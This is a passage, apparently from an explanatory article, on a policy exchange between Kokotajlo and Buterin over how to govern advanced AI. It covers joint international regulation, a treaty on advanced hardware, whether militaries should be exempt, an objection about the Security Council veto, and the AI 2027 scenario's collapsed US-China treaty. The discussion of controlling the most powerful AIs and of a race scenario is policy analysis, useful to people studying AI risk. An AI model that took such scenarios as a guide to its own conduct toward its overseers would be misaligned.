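Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that people should not assume that one dominant, well-behaved AI is the only way forward. But he did not trust defenses alone, because in his view the most powerful AIs at any time have to be trustworthy, even if weaker ones are not. He wants countries to regulate the development of advanced AI together, which he wrote would create a single authority only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. He thought this could work even if attackers generally have the advantage over defenders.

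Such control would lengthen A in the inequality for everyone. Defenders would not need to catch up, provided that the control covered the leader. Buterin has also said the most robust way to slow risky AI is probably a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and his weekly signatures would be one way to enforce it. The two men are closer on this than on anything else in the exchange. But Buterin insists that armed forces must not be exempt, because he considers them and the companies close to them the main source of danger.

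Noah Weinberger, a student of political science, objected that the Security Council is a poor model because any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, and two of them, the United States and China, are competing to build this technology. He thought a treaty between those two countries was possible in theory, but that agreements among middle powers such as Canada and the European Union were more likely. Agreements among middle powers would not bind the leading developers.

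In *AI 2027*, the United States and China get a chance at a treaty in November 2027. China, whose best AI is three months behind, offers large concessions in return for a pause, and the American public mostly supports talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why the United States should stop when it is winning, and the race continues.
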